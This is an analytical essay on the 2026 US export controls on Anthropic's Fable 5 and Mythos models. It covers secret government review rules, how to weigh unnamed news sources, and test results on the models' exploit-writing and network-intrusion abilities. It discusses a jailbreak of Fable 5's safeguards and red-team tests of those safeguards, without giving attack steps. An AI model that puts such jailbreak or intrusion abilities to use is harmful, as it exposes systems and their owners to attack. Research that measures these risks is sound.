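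In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), five of the nine Supreme Court justices found that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's voting-rights explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census "seems to have been contrived". They sent the decision back to the department, and the census went ahead without the question. The court said judges can't reject a decision merely because an official also had unstated political reasons. Ross lost because the evidence suggested that the reason he gave had played hardly any part in his decision.

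Internal dates showed that Ross had made his decision before he found a reason for it. Public statements alone would not have exposed this, because the Justice Department's letter was genuine. For Fable 5, the equivalent question is whether officials wanted to restrict Anthropic before they had a jailbreak to cite. The closest parallel is the report that the NSA did, but the agency may have had an older security concern, so the timing alone would not show that it lacked a security reason.

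A court may never see the equivalent record for Fable 5. Ross's opponents used the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agency decisions, but the 2018 export control act exempts export control decisions from most of that law. Opponents of the June order therefore have to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and a judge could rule on those arguments without asking why officials acted.

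### GPT-5.6 and the word "shared"

On 24 June, Altman told OpenAI's staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the government had requested it. The Information reported his remarks and quoted a memo from the next day, in which he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period".

The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick also called Altman. According to The Decoder's summary of The Information's report, he warned OpenAI against going ahead without approval from more agencies. Axios' source gave a milder account, saying Lutnick wanted to be sure the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

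On 26 June OpenAI announced a limited preview for "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". This wording could easily suggest that OpenAI had picked its partners and just informed officials. The company was franker with reporters that day. Roytburg and Nolan wrote that, according to OpenAI, the government had to clear customers before they got access. OpenAI said that it shared names and the government gave feedback.

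Further evidence came from a lawsuit over government records, in which ONCD produced an index on 30 October of documents it refused to release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that 28 of them, dated between 25 June and 17 September, were messages to AI labs listing the trusted partners cleared to use a model before its release. The names came from confidential customer lists ONCD had received. The earliest message has the same date as Altman's memo, but the index does not identify the labs, so the message may not concern OpenAI.

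| Date | Speaker | Audience | Description of the government's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | Altman, in The Information | Staff | "approving access customer by customer" |
| 26 June | OpenAI | Public | Partners' participation "shared with the government" |
| 26 June | OpenAI, in Roytburg and Nolan | Reporters | OpenAI shares names and the government gives feedback |
| June | White House official, in Axios | Reporters | "no such permission is required or granted" |
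| 30 October | ONCD, in Bot Mutiny | Opponent in a lawsuit | Messages named partners with clearance for early access |

These descriptions suggest that OpenAI proposed customers and that officials approved them, even if no law required their approval. OpenAI's public wording was true but didn't mention approval by officials, the detail that would have mattered most to a customer waiting for access.

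All the speakers had a reason for their choice of words. Altman was explaining a delay to his employees, and it suited him to put the responsibility on the government. The public post had to be acceptable to an administration that called the process voluntary. The memo is probably the best description, because it was specific and some of its readers would have handled the approvals and noticed a mistake. But a leaked memo is not automatically more honest than a public post, since executives also try to impress their staff.

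Kessler later made the pressure on companies fairly explicit. When asked in July how the government could make the next company cooperate, he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not cooperate.

OpenAI had promised a wider release "in the coming weeks", and Altman hoped in his memo for one a "couple of weeks later". The public release on 9 July met both timelines, coming 13 days after the preview began and 14 days after the memo. Altman's more precise timeline is the better test, because even a release in August might have kept the public promise.

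The model's quick release fits OpenAI's explanation that the government wanted time to check it, but doesn't show that the check was necessary. Altman said afterwards that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*. If those changes were substantial, the delay probably made the model safer. But Altman wanted to stay on good terms with the officials he was praising, so a list of the changes would be better evidence than his description.

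### What secrecy hides

The government has had written rules for reviewing new models since August but has kept them secret. Trump's executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on early users. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that it was unclear who could qualify as a trusted partner, or whether foreign governments could.

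The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon sent 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) is subtitled "Very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, its legal basis, the trusted partners, and the terms on which companies join a related cybersecurity clearinghouse.

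On 30 October ONCD refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which came to 60 pages and included the seven-page framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that ONCD refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. ONCD's reasons included national security, confidential business information and the privacy of internal advice.

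Without those seven pages, it will be much harder to check the claim when the next company blames the government for a delay. Outsiders can't tell which models the framework covers, how long a review may last in practice, or what happens to a company that declines one. A company short of chips could cite the framework as an excuse, or officials could use it to slow down a company they disliked, and either would look like an ordinary review to outsiders.

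Nobody outside the government can count the is-informed letters either. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had sent one to any other AI developer. A lack of news about such letters is weak evidence that none exist, because the letters are private and a company may prefer to comply quietly.

Technical evidence may also become scarcer. Trump's order created a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and let the head of the NSA decide when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to the Office of Senator Budd (2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a report that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while the administration implemented the order.

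Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a published jailbreak would help attackers. One critic quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* accepted that the government might need to classify its tests, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Secrecy can also hurt the government. In an August letter to the administration, released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators allowed that the administration "may have been responding to real security concerns" in June. If it was, releasing the evidence it is withholding could help prove that.

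### How the records might come out

Anybody can file a request under the Freedom of Information Act, but the wait can be long. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* says the backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, when the Department of Education took 171 days on average to complete a simple request. A requester who sues can ask a judge to read the withheld records privately and decide whether the government's reasons for secrecy are valid. Even a refusal can provide information, as ONCD's index did.

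A lawsuit over the decision itself can sometimes force the release of more information, as Anthropic's case against the Pentagon did. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5, sued over the export order on 23 June. A week later Lutnick lifted the controls, so the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide.

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments, can read documents that outsiders can't and interview the officials involved. The Commerce Department's inspector general investigated Ross's census testimony and reported in 2021 that he had misrepresented his full reasons to Congress. The Justice Department declined to prosecute him. The process took three years. Trump's dismissal of more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025 may have made the remaining ones more cautious.

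Hearings are faster. Kessler answered questions on the order about a month after Lutnick signed it, and members of Congress can send written questions afterwards. They would probably learn most from questions that are hard to answer vaguely, such as on what date CAISI or the NSA finished its first assessment of Fable 5.

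## Reading news reports that rest on unnamed sources

While official records stay secret, most of what outsiders know about motives in June 2026 comes from sources whom reporters did not name. Some of these sources took part in the calls, but they risked little by slanting their accounts because the public could not hold them accountable. Their claims still deserve more weight than an anonymous post online, because editors usually know who an unnamed source is and a news organisation stakes its reputation on what it prints. How much more weight they deserve depends on details that readers often skip.

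### Tracing a claim to its origin

The first step is to find the outlet that originally reported the claim. Later articles usually name it but often drop qualifications that were in its report. Then it helps to copy down exactly how that outlet described its source. An "administration official" works for the government, while a "person close to Anthropic" might be an employee or an investor. Someone "briefed on the discussions" probably wasn't part of them, and "a person familiar with the matter" could be almost anyone.

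Politico's account of 12 June, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, relies on two administration officials and a senior White House official, who were not authorised to discuss the episode. Two of them said that when the White House tried to reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, it was told he was at a wellness retreat. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "absolutely false". Both sides could be telling the truth, because the officials were repeating what somebody had told them. The spokesperson is more credible about where Amodei was, because the company answered on the record and many of his colleagues would have known if it was lying.

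A named source can still be far from the event. The NSA's director told Senator Mark Warner that Mythos had broken into nearly all of the agency's classified systems. Warner's account then reached The Economist, and later TechSpot. Anyone in that chain could have dropped a detail, such as the fact that the break-in was part of an authorised exercise.

The next thing to check is whether the reporter saw a document. Reporters from Bloomberg, Reuters and The New York Times all saw Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June, so readers don't have to rely on an unnamed source for its main demands. But a person close to Anthropic told Wired that the letter did not mention China, while Reuters reported that it warned of military intelligence users in China and Russia. Mayer Brown notes that the export rule Lutnick cited is tied to those countries. Wired's source may have been describing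 the letter's wording, and Reuters may have been describing what the rule means.

### Counting origins instead of articles

Suppose each of five news reports is three times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 3⁵, or 243 to 1, and a reader who started at even odds should now be 99.6% sure the claim is true. If four of the reports repeat the first, the ratio is still 3 to 1, and the reader should be only 75% sure.

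News outlets often copy one another. For *The Production of Information in an Online World* (2020), Julia Cagé, Nicolas Hervé and Marie-Luce Viaud collected everything that French news media published online in 2013. Other outlets reproduced a quarter of news stories less than four minutes after publication, and only about a third of the content was original.

Readers often fail to adjust when several reports rest on the same source. In four experiments, Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil found that people were as confident in a conclusion when all the articles supporting it drew on one primary source as when they drew on several (*The Illusion of Consensus*, 2019). Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes found in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus* (2022) that people adjusted better when the experimenters made clear which sources were independent, which news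 stories seldom do.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman explained the underlying problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If a follower would agree with the guru whether or not a claim was true, the follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. Goldman argued that a second opinion adds evidence only if the second person is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. He applied the same reasoning to rumours that people pass on uncritically.

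David Coady replied in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that this principle does not always hold. People can be good at choosing whom to follow, so a guru with many sensible followers may deserve more trust than a guru with none. In *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), Jennifer Lackey argued that people who rely on the same source can still add support if each judges its reliability and watches for contrary evidence. Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019) suggests checking whether we could have predicted that two people would agree. If so, their shared opinion is worth only as much as the opinion of one of them alone.

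These replies matter for news because good newsrooms check a rival's story before repeating it. Suppose each of the four later outlets makes some calls, then runs the story 90% of the time if it is true and 60% of the time if it is false. Each outlet's report multiplies the ratio by 1.5, bringing the total to about 15 to 1, which is much better than 3 but far short of 243. This assumes that the four outlets call different people, since four calls to one press office count as a single check.

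### How accurate unnamed sources are

It is hard to measure how often unnamed sources are right, because only the newsroom knows who they are, so researchers can't question them. Researchers usually study newspaper accuracy by asking the people in a story whether the reporter got it right. For *Accuracy Matters* (2005), Scott Maier surveyed 4,800 people cited by 14 American newspapers, and they found errors in 61% of the local news and feature stories.

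Merger rumours are easier to study because a merger either happens or it doesn't. In *Rumor Has It* (2015), Kenneth Ahern and Denis Sosyura examined 501 merger rumours that the press reported between 2000 and 2011. About a third came true. Rumours were more reliable when the journalist was experienced and knew the industry, and less reliable when the wording was vague or the company was famous. On average, the supposed targets' share prices jumped and then lost part of the gain, which shows that investors had believed the reports too readily.

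A source may have told the truth about a merger that never happened, since real talks can fail. Reports about a past phone call may also be more accurate than reports about a future deal. Still, the one-third figure is a reminder that a confident story in the business press can easily be wrong.

Newspapers have long used unnamed sources. Matt Duffy and Ann Williams compared front pages of The New York Times and The Washington Post from 1958 to 2008 and found that the use of unnamed sources peaked in the 1960s and 1970s (*Use of Unnamed Sources Drops From Peak in 1960s and 1970s*, 2011). How often newspapers use such sources doesn't show how often the sources are right.

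### Whose side the sources were on

Most of the unnamed sources who described the events of June made their own side look reasonable. People close to Anthropic stressed the 90-minute deadline and the lack of detail about the threat, while people close to the administration stressed how patiently officials had asked for help. People familiar with Amazon told reporters that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been answering a government request, or had raised the jailbreak on a call about something else. Two of them also told Herrera and Nolan about his conversation with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The reporters wrote that Jassy had said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models. That makes it seem less likely that Amazon had turned against Anthropic, in which it has invested at least $13 billion.

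Politico, Axios, Fortune and The New York Times all reported the deadline, but their reports have somewhere between one and four separate origins. Politico, Axios and Fortune each attributed it to a person close to Anthropic or familiar with it, and this may have been the same person each time. The Times cited "people briefed on the discussions", without saying which side they were on. The deadline probably existed, but the number of articles is weak evidence for it.

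Sources who weaken their own side's case deserve more attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a reprint of the Times story, reports that several officials called Amazon's document misleading because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same worrying abilities. That undercut the government's reason for singling out Anthropic. But the administration was divided, and the same story describes officials looking for a way out of the dispute. They may have been using the press to argue against their colleagues.

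*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) reports another reason for the order, which an official gave the night it was issued. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This explanation received less attention than the jailbreak, but the official gave it before either side had much time to prepare a story. It could be the main reason or just one official's opinion. Dated records of repairs to government systems would help show which.

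### Suspected Chinese access

On 13 June Semafor reported that the White House had imposed the controls on Mythos "partly over suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed it". Its source was one person familiar with the matter. Semafor said it did not know how the White House had learned of the issue, which organisation was involved, or how that organisation had gained access.

The report claims that officials had a suspicion and that the suspicion influenced the order. It doesn't establish that any Chinese group used the model. The word "partly" makes the suspicion a contributing reason at most.

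Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the export controls, but this doesn't cover earlier conversations. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that several weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company. Anthropic's statement could therefore be true even if that company was the group Semafor's source had in mind.

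Gizmodo made that connection after The Washington Post wrote about a Korean telecommunications firm with suspected ties to China. If Gizmodo is right, officials were worried about a customer that Anthropic itself had enrolled, which is much less alarming than a secret break-in. If Gizmodo is wrong, Semafor's report still rests on one unnamed person. Either way, the two reports together are not good evidence that Chinese spies got into Mythos.

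The case against the Korean firm also looks weak. Wired found that SK Telecom earned only about $1.9 million from China in 2024 and employed seven people there. It once had closer ties, including a stake of about 6.6% in a unit of the state-owned carrier China Unicom, but it sold that stake in 2009. It kept a small interest in a joint venture with the carrier, which it valued at roughly $17 million in a 2025 filing. Its parent group has much larger Chinese businesses, which may be what worried officials.

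FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, estimated a roughly 20% chance that an organisation with substantial links to China had meaningful access to Mythos before the order. The estimate is based mostly on the same public reports, so it shouldn't count as new evidence. It does show that someone can think SK Telecom almost certainly used the model and still doubt that China did.

Learning the group's name and seeing a record of its access would strengthen Semafor's claim most. A second source from a different side would also help. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked the Commerce Department for the factual basis of its finding about military intelligence. A detailed answer could confirm the suspicion or show that officials had little evidence for it.

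### The growing Glasswing list

The Washington Post's report of 15 June is more specific and so easier to check. Gyu (2026), in *Did the U.S. government's export restrictions on Anthropic's model*, attributes the report's central claims to White House officials. They said the administration had approved the list of 111 organisations before it learned of the 50 or so others, and that it began to consider export controls when Anthropic took several days to identify them.

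The numbers roughly match Anthropic's public announcement on 2 June that it had added 150 organisations, since 111 plus about 50 is about 161. Readers can usually accept a fact that opponents agree on, and people on Anthropic's side have also confirmed that the government asked it to cut off a telecommunications company and that it complied.

The accusation that Anthropic went beyond what officials had approved is less certain. According to Wired, Anthropic said the expansion followed "several weeks of close collaboration" with outside experts and the government. Summaries of the Post's report also differ on where the Korean firm appeared. Gizmodo, like Herrera and Nolan, puts it among the 50 or so late additions, while Gyu writes that it was on the list Anthropic submitted. If that means the list of 111, the administration had approved the firm before objecting to it. The two lists and the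 emails that delivered them would settle this.

The Post reported that the NSA wanted export controls before the launch, which is the claim in its report that bears most directly on motive. People familiar with the matter told The New York Times that NSA officials were not involved in the 12 June decision. A White House official told Politico that the administration had consulted the agency about Amazon's findings. All three claims can be true if the NSA had asked for controls earlier and gave an opinion on the findings, but had no say in the final decision. That explanation is possible but a little strained.

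It may be more useful to ask what each source wanted. The Times reported that White House and intelligence officials were promoting a classified contract that would let the NSA use Anthropic's technology. People who wanted that contract had a reason to keep the agency out of the dispute, and White House officials had a reason to claim the NSA's support. An NSA memo dated before 9 June would be stronger evidence than another anonymous account.

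### The "lack of seriousness"

Axios quoted a source familiar with the government's thinking who blamed Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Politico quoted one of three people "familiar with the government's thinking" saying almost exactly the same thing, including the complaint that Anthropic had dismissed the jailbreak as isolated.

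Two people who share an opinion would rarely put it in the same long sentence by chance. Either one person spoke to both outlets, or somebody in the administration's circle was giving out a prepared line. The two articles should count as one origin.

Other outlets reported similar complaints. Fox Business cited a senior official who blamed Anthropic's reaction. In an Axios story on the personality clashes, a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company's first position was "this is not a real issue". David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued much the same under his own name. These statements are good evidence that officials thought Anthropic was being dismissive, or at least wanted the public to think so, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic refused to do anything. A source close to the company denied that it had refused.

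The complaint is also slightly awkward for the government, because if a more respectful response would have prevented the order, the jailbreak was not a sufficient reason for it. A defender could reply that the source used "taking it seriously" to mean fixing the flaw. In that case, the danger was still the reason, and Anthropic's attitude mattered only because the danger remained. Notes from the phone calls would show how much officials talked about the flaw compared with the company's manner. Drafts of Lutnick's letter would be even better evidence, because if officials had finished it before they first called Anthropic, nothing Amodei said on the phone could have caused it.

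In the table below, a claim is strong if people on opposing sides agree on it or someone has confirmed it on the record. It is fair if one side backs it and it has some outside support, and weak if it comes from a single origin or its sources conflict.

| Claim | Who reported it | Grade | What would raise the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos | Semafor | Weak, or strong if the group was SK Telecom | The group's name |
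| The suspicion contributed to the order | Semafor | Weak | A second source, or internal messages about the order |
| The government had a Korean firm's access revoked | The Washington Post, then Wired | Strong | The written request |
| Anthropic exceeded the approved list | The Washington Post | Fair | Both lists, with dates |
| The NSA wanted controls before the launch | The Washington Post | Weak | A dated memo |
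| Officials thought Anthropic was not taking the jailbreak seriously | Axios and Politico | Strong | Notes from the calls |
| A more serious response would have prevented the order | Axios and Politico | Weak | Drafts of the letter |

### When the company supplies the evidence

Reporters often depend on the company they cover, even when they are sceptical of it, because it decides who gets an interview and who sees a document. A reporter who expects to need the same contacts again also has a reason not to annoy them, although readers can rarely tell whether this changed a story.

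A company's choice of who sees a report can affect coverage in several outlets. Anthropic gave Amazon's report on the jailbreak to Katie Moussouris, the security expert who thought the government had overreacted, and Axios, the Washington Examiner and The New York Times all quoted her. On PBS NewsHour, in an interview credited to Sy and Hudgins, a Wall Street Journal reporter then said that "a lot of cybersecurity experts who have seen the report" thought other models could do similar things. But Moussouris had written that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it. Others may have seen it by then, or the reporter may have meant experts who had only read about it.

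More than 80 security executives and experts also signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, Reuters reported. Their views on how defenders use AI are valuable, but most of them probably had no better access to Amazon's findings than the public did. The letter may therefore add very little to an account of the findings from one person who read them.

Politico, Axios, Fortune, Semafor, The New York Times and the Washington Examiner all printed Amazon's remark that it is "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel" on security risks. The remark only describes what governments often do, but someone who read it in several of these outlets could come away certain that the government had asked Amazon about Fable 5.

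Governments can use the press in the same way. On 8 September 2002 The New York Times reported, citing unnamed American officials, that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for making nuclear weapons material. Vice President Dick Cheney cited the story on television that morning. The newspaper had got the claim from the government, but to viewers the story sounded like independent support. Investigators later concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

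### How errors grow on derivative pages

A derivative page retells other people's reporting without adding its own. Tech Jack Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 Returns With Nationality Controls* (2026) said that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 on about 18 June, with new controls based on nationality. But the model was still offline that evening, as Herrera and Nolan reported, and it came back on 1 July.

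The mistake is easy to miss because the page looks careful, with a verification box and a warning that some figures are unconfirmed. But the box lists all the primary source links as broken, and part of the support for the new controls is the site's own earlier coverage. The error may have come from stories on 18 June about a possible deal, or from an Anthropic executive's prediction that the models would return within days. Anyone who relied on that date would think the suspension had lasted six days and that Anthropic had quickly found a way to check nationality. That would make its explanation for cutting off Americans look doubtful.

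Semafor's claim about China changed as other outlets retold it. O'Brien (2026), in *China may have accessed Mythos*, attributed the suspicion to Semafor and correctly described "a group linked to China", but the headline named the country instead. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) sensibly added "if confirmed", but changed the model from Mythos to Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only three days before the order, so in this version the access could not have happened in April or May. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cited more than one unnamed source, while Semafor had cited one person. Nolan also wrote that the government suspected the group had already used the jailbreak Amazon discovered, although Semafor had said it was unclear how the group got access.

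Two versions of a single Reuters story describe Lutnick's action differently, which can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. One gives an order of events, in which he took action "after warning" of a risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. In the version Dawn published, he gave a motive, saying he acted "because officials feared" that risk.

Automated summaries can make larger changes. The page for the OECD's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) has a summary, labelled as AI-generated, that says the Korean firm had "unauthorized access" to Anthropic's models. Anthropic had given the firm access through Glasswing. The summary also presents that access as the reason for the controls and leaves out the jailbreak. The page warns that its content doesn't represent the OECD's official views, but someone who saw only the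 OECD's name in a search result could easily mistake the claim for an official OECD finding.

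## Testing whether the danger was real

Anyone with access to a model can test what it does, even if people argue for years about what officials believed or what Anthropic wanted. Tests can show whether the model could do what people feared, whether weaker, publicly available models could already do it, and whether the safeguards held. They can't show why a company or a government restricted the model. A company that lacks chips may also have a dangerous model, so proof of danger barely favours one motive over another. Proof that the model was harmless would be more informative, because it would mean the stated reason was at best an honest mistake.

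### What Mythos Preview could do

To break into a computer through a software flaw, someone has to find the flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the computer do something its owner didn't intend. Anthropic said Mythos Preview was a leap forward at both, but the evidence is much stronger for writing exploits.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests. In one, the models tried to exploit flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181, a success rate of 72% according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The newsletter pointed out that Anthropic had tested only one of Firefox's layers of defence, so these exploits could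 not have taken over a user's computer. Most of the successes relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. Without those two, the model generally made only partial progress.

Another test covered about 1,000 open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never got higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control over what the program does next, in ten programs.

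Anthropic chose, ran and published both tests, so results from outsiders deserve more weight. The most independent ones are in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, which designed its own tasks. On expert-level puzzles, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps required to take over the network. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

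The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was given access, but could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

A month later the results improved. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Shah wrote that Mythos appeared to have gained new abilities. The research organisation Epoch AI gives a more mundane explanation in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It says there were two versions, an early internal one and a stronger one that Glasswing partners received on 7 April. The institute seems to have tested the early version first.

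Ten attempts is also a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 45% would score 3 or fewer about a quarter of the time, and 6 or more about as often, so the change from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself. Completing Cooling Tower is better evidence, because no model had done it before.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of two academic tests from May that measured exploits more precisely. For one of them, ExploitBench, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd collected 41 old flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine with 21 of them. No other model did so in the standard set-up, though one did it twice with the help of private software. Anthropic supported the benchmark's development and ran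 the Claude models itself, but a program scored the attempts, and the academics checked Anthropic's results and transcripts.

The other test, ExploitGym, used 898 old flaws and switched off some common defences. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws in the intended way, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. But one other model also often succeeded against the core of the Linux operating system, one of the hardest targets.

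Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in AI hacking ability, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months. In April, Mythos Preview was probably the best model at writing exploits by a clear margin, but the two models' ranges overlap.

### More than 10,000 flaws

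On 22 May Anthropic announced that its roughly 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations made public, and found that the total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

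These numbers show that Mythos Preview was useful, but not how much better it was than older models at finding flaws. Anthropic had promised up to $100 million of free use, and a company that searches much harder than before will find more flaws with almost any decent tool. A fair test would give an old model and a new one the same code and budget.

The curl project, which maintains a widely used data transfer program, is a useful exception because its developers had already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five flaws, and the developers accepted one, which was of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools had. Curl is only one project, and it is among the most thoroughly checked in the world, so this result may understate what the model could do elsewhere.

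Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By May the model had reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these serious ones. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were both real and high or critical, so the serious rating held up for about 69% of the real flaws. Agreement was higher in a smaller sample that Anthropic reported in April, in which its contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases.

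The software's maintainers were stricter still. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger almost five months after the launch. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Of 26,153 reported findings, the ledger listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Anthropic's dashboard showed that developers had fixed 421. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, but his figures come from Anthropic's own pages.

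Most of the unfixed flaws had not yet reached a maintainer, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up, so the small number of fixes doesn't mean that the other flaws are imaginary. The model probably found thousands of real flaws, but fewer serious ones than its own ratings suggested.

### The critics' small models

The best-known challenge to Anthropic's claims came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small, cheap models the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Anyone can download most of these models. All eight found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system whose discovery Anthropic had presented as a major achievement. The smallest model cost 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The Decoder's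 *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported on this and a second study with similar results.

Fort's models had a large advantage. He gave them the function that contained the flaw, explained where its data came from, and in some tests hinted at what to consider. Mythos Preview began with a whole project and an instruction that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." Anthropic's set-up helped by telling each copy of the model to focus on one file, but Claude chose which files looked promising. Mythos Preview then had to find the faulty code, run the program to test whether the flaw was real, and write a report with a working demonstration. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* makes the same objection to AISLE's comparison.

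Two days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, a reader pointed out that the smallest model still reported a flaw when he gave it the repaired code. AISLE then ran seven models on the repaired FreeBSD function, and they wrongly called it vulnerable in 13 of 19 runs. The smallest model reported a flaw every time, whether or not there was one. Its warning therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and would not help a programmer judge whether the code is vulnerable.

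One small model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b, did much better. It recognised both the flawed and the repaired code in every run, and was the only one of eight models to work out fully how a subtle 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system could crash a computer. This is the critics' best result, though the model was given the relevant code and failed a simpler test elsewhere in the study.

Fort replied that a good system narrows the search before it uses the model, so giving the model a single function to examine is realistic. AISLE's record partly supports him. He wrote that its system had found more than 180 flaws that outsiders had confirmed, and Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) credits it with six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl. In a later post, AISLE relied on public credits from software maintainers, which are harder to inflate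 than a company's own count.

But AISLE's system has used many models, including Anthropic's, so its record is evidence of what experts can build around a model, not that small models could do the whole job. Testing that would require letting the small models search entire projects on the same budget as Mythos Preview, then counting real flaws and false alarms. Fort acknowledged that he had not done this, and that Mythos was almost certainly very capable. He complained that Anthropic had exaggerated how exclusive the ability was, and he may well be right about finding flaws. The security writer Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), calling it "just not true" that Mythos is better at this than other models.

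The critics have much less evidence about exploits. Fort's models could discuss how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, but none proposed the method Mythos Preview had used to get around a shortage of space. A few proposed others, which AISLE did not test.

### What the tests of Fable 5 showed

The main question about Fable 5 was whether the safeguards around the underlying Mythos model held. Each main piece of evidence came from a different combination of testers, funders and publishers.

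| Evidence | Who chose the test | Who paid | Who published the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the safeguards before launch | Anthropic, which invited outsiders to try | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amazon's report | Amazon's researchers | Presumably Amazon | Nobody in full; Anthropic and Moussouris described it |
| Katie Moussouris's review | Anthropic, which asked for it | Not Anthropic, by her account | Luta Security, her company |
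| Comparison with eight other models | Anthropic | Presumably Anthropic | Anthropic |
| CAISI's tests of the safeguards | Presumably CAISI | Presumably the US government | Only Anthropic |

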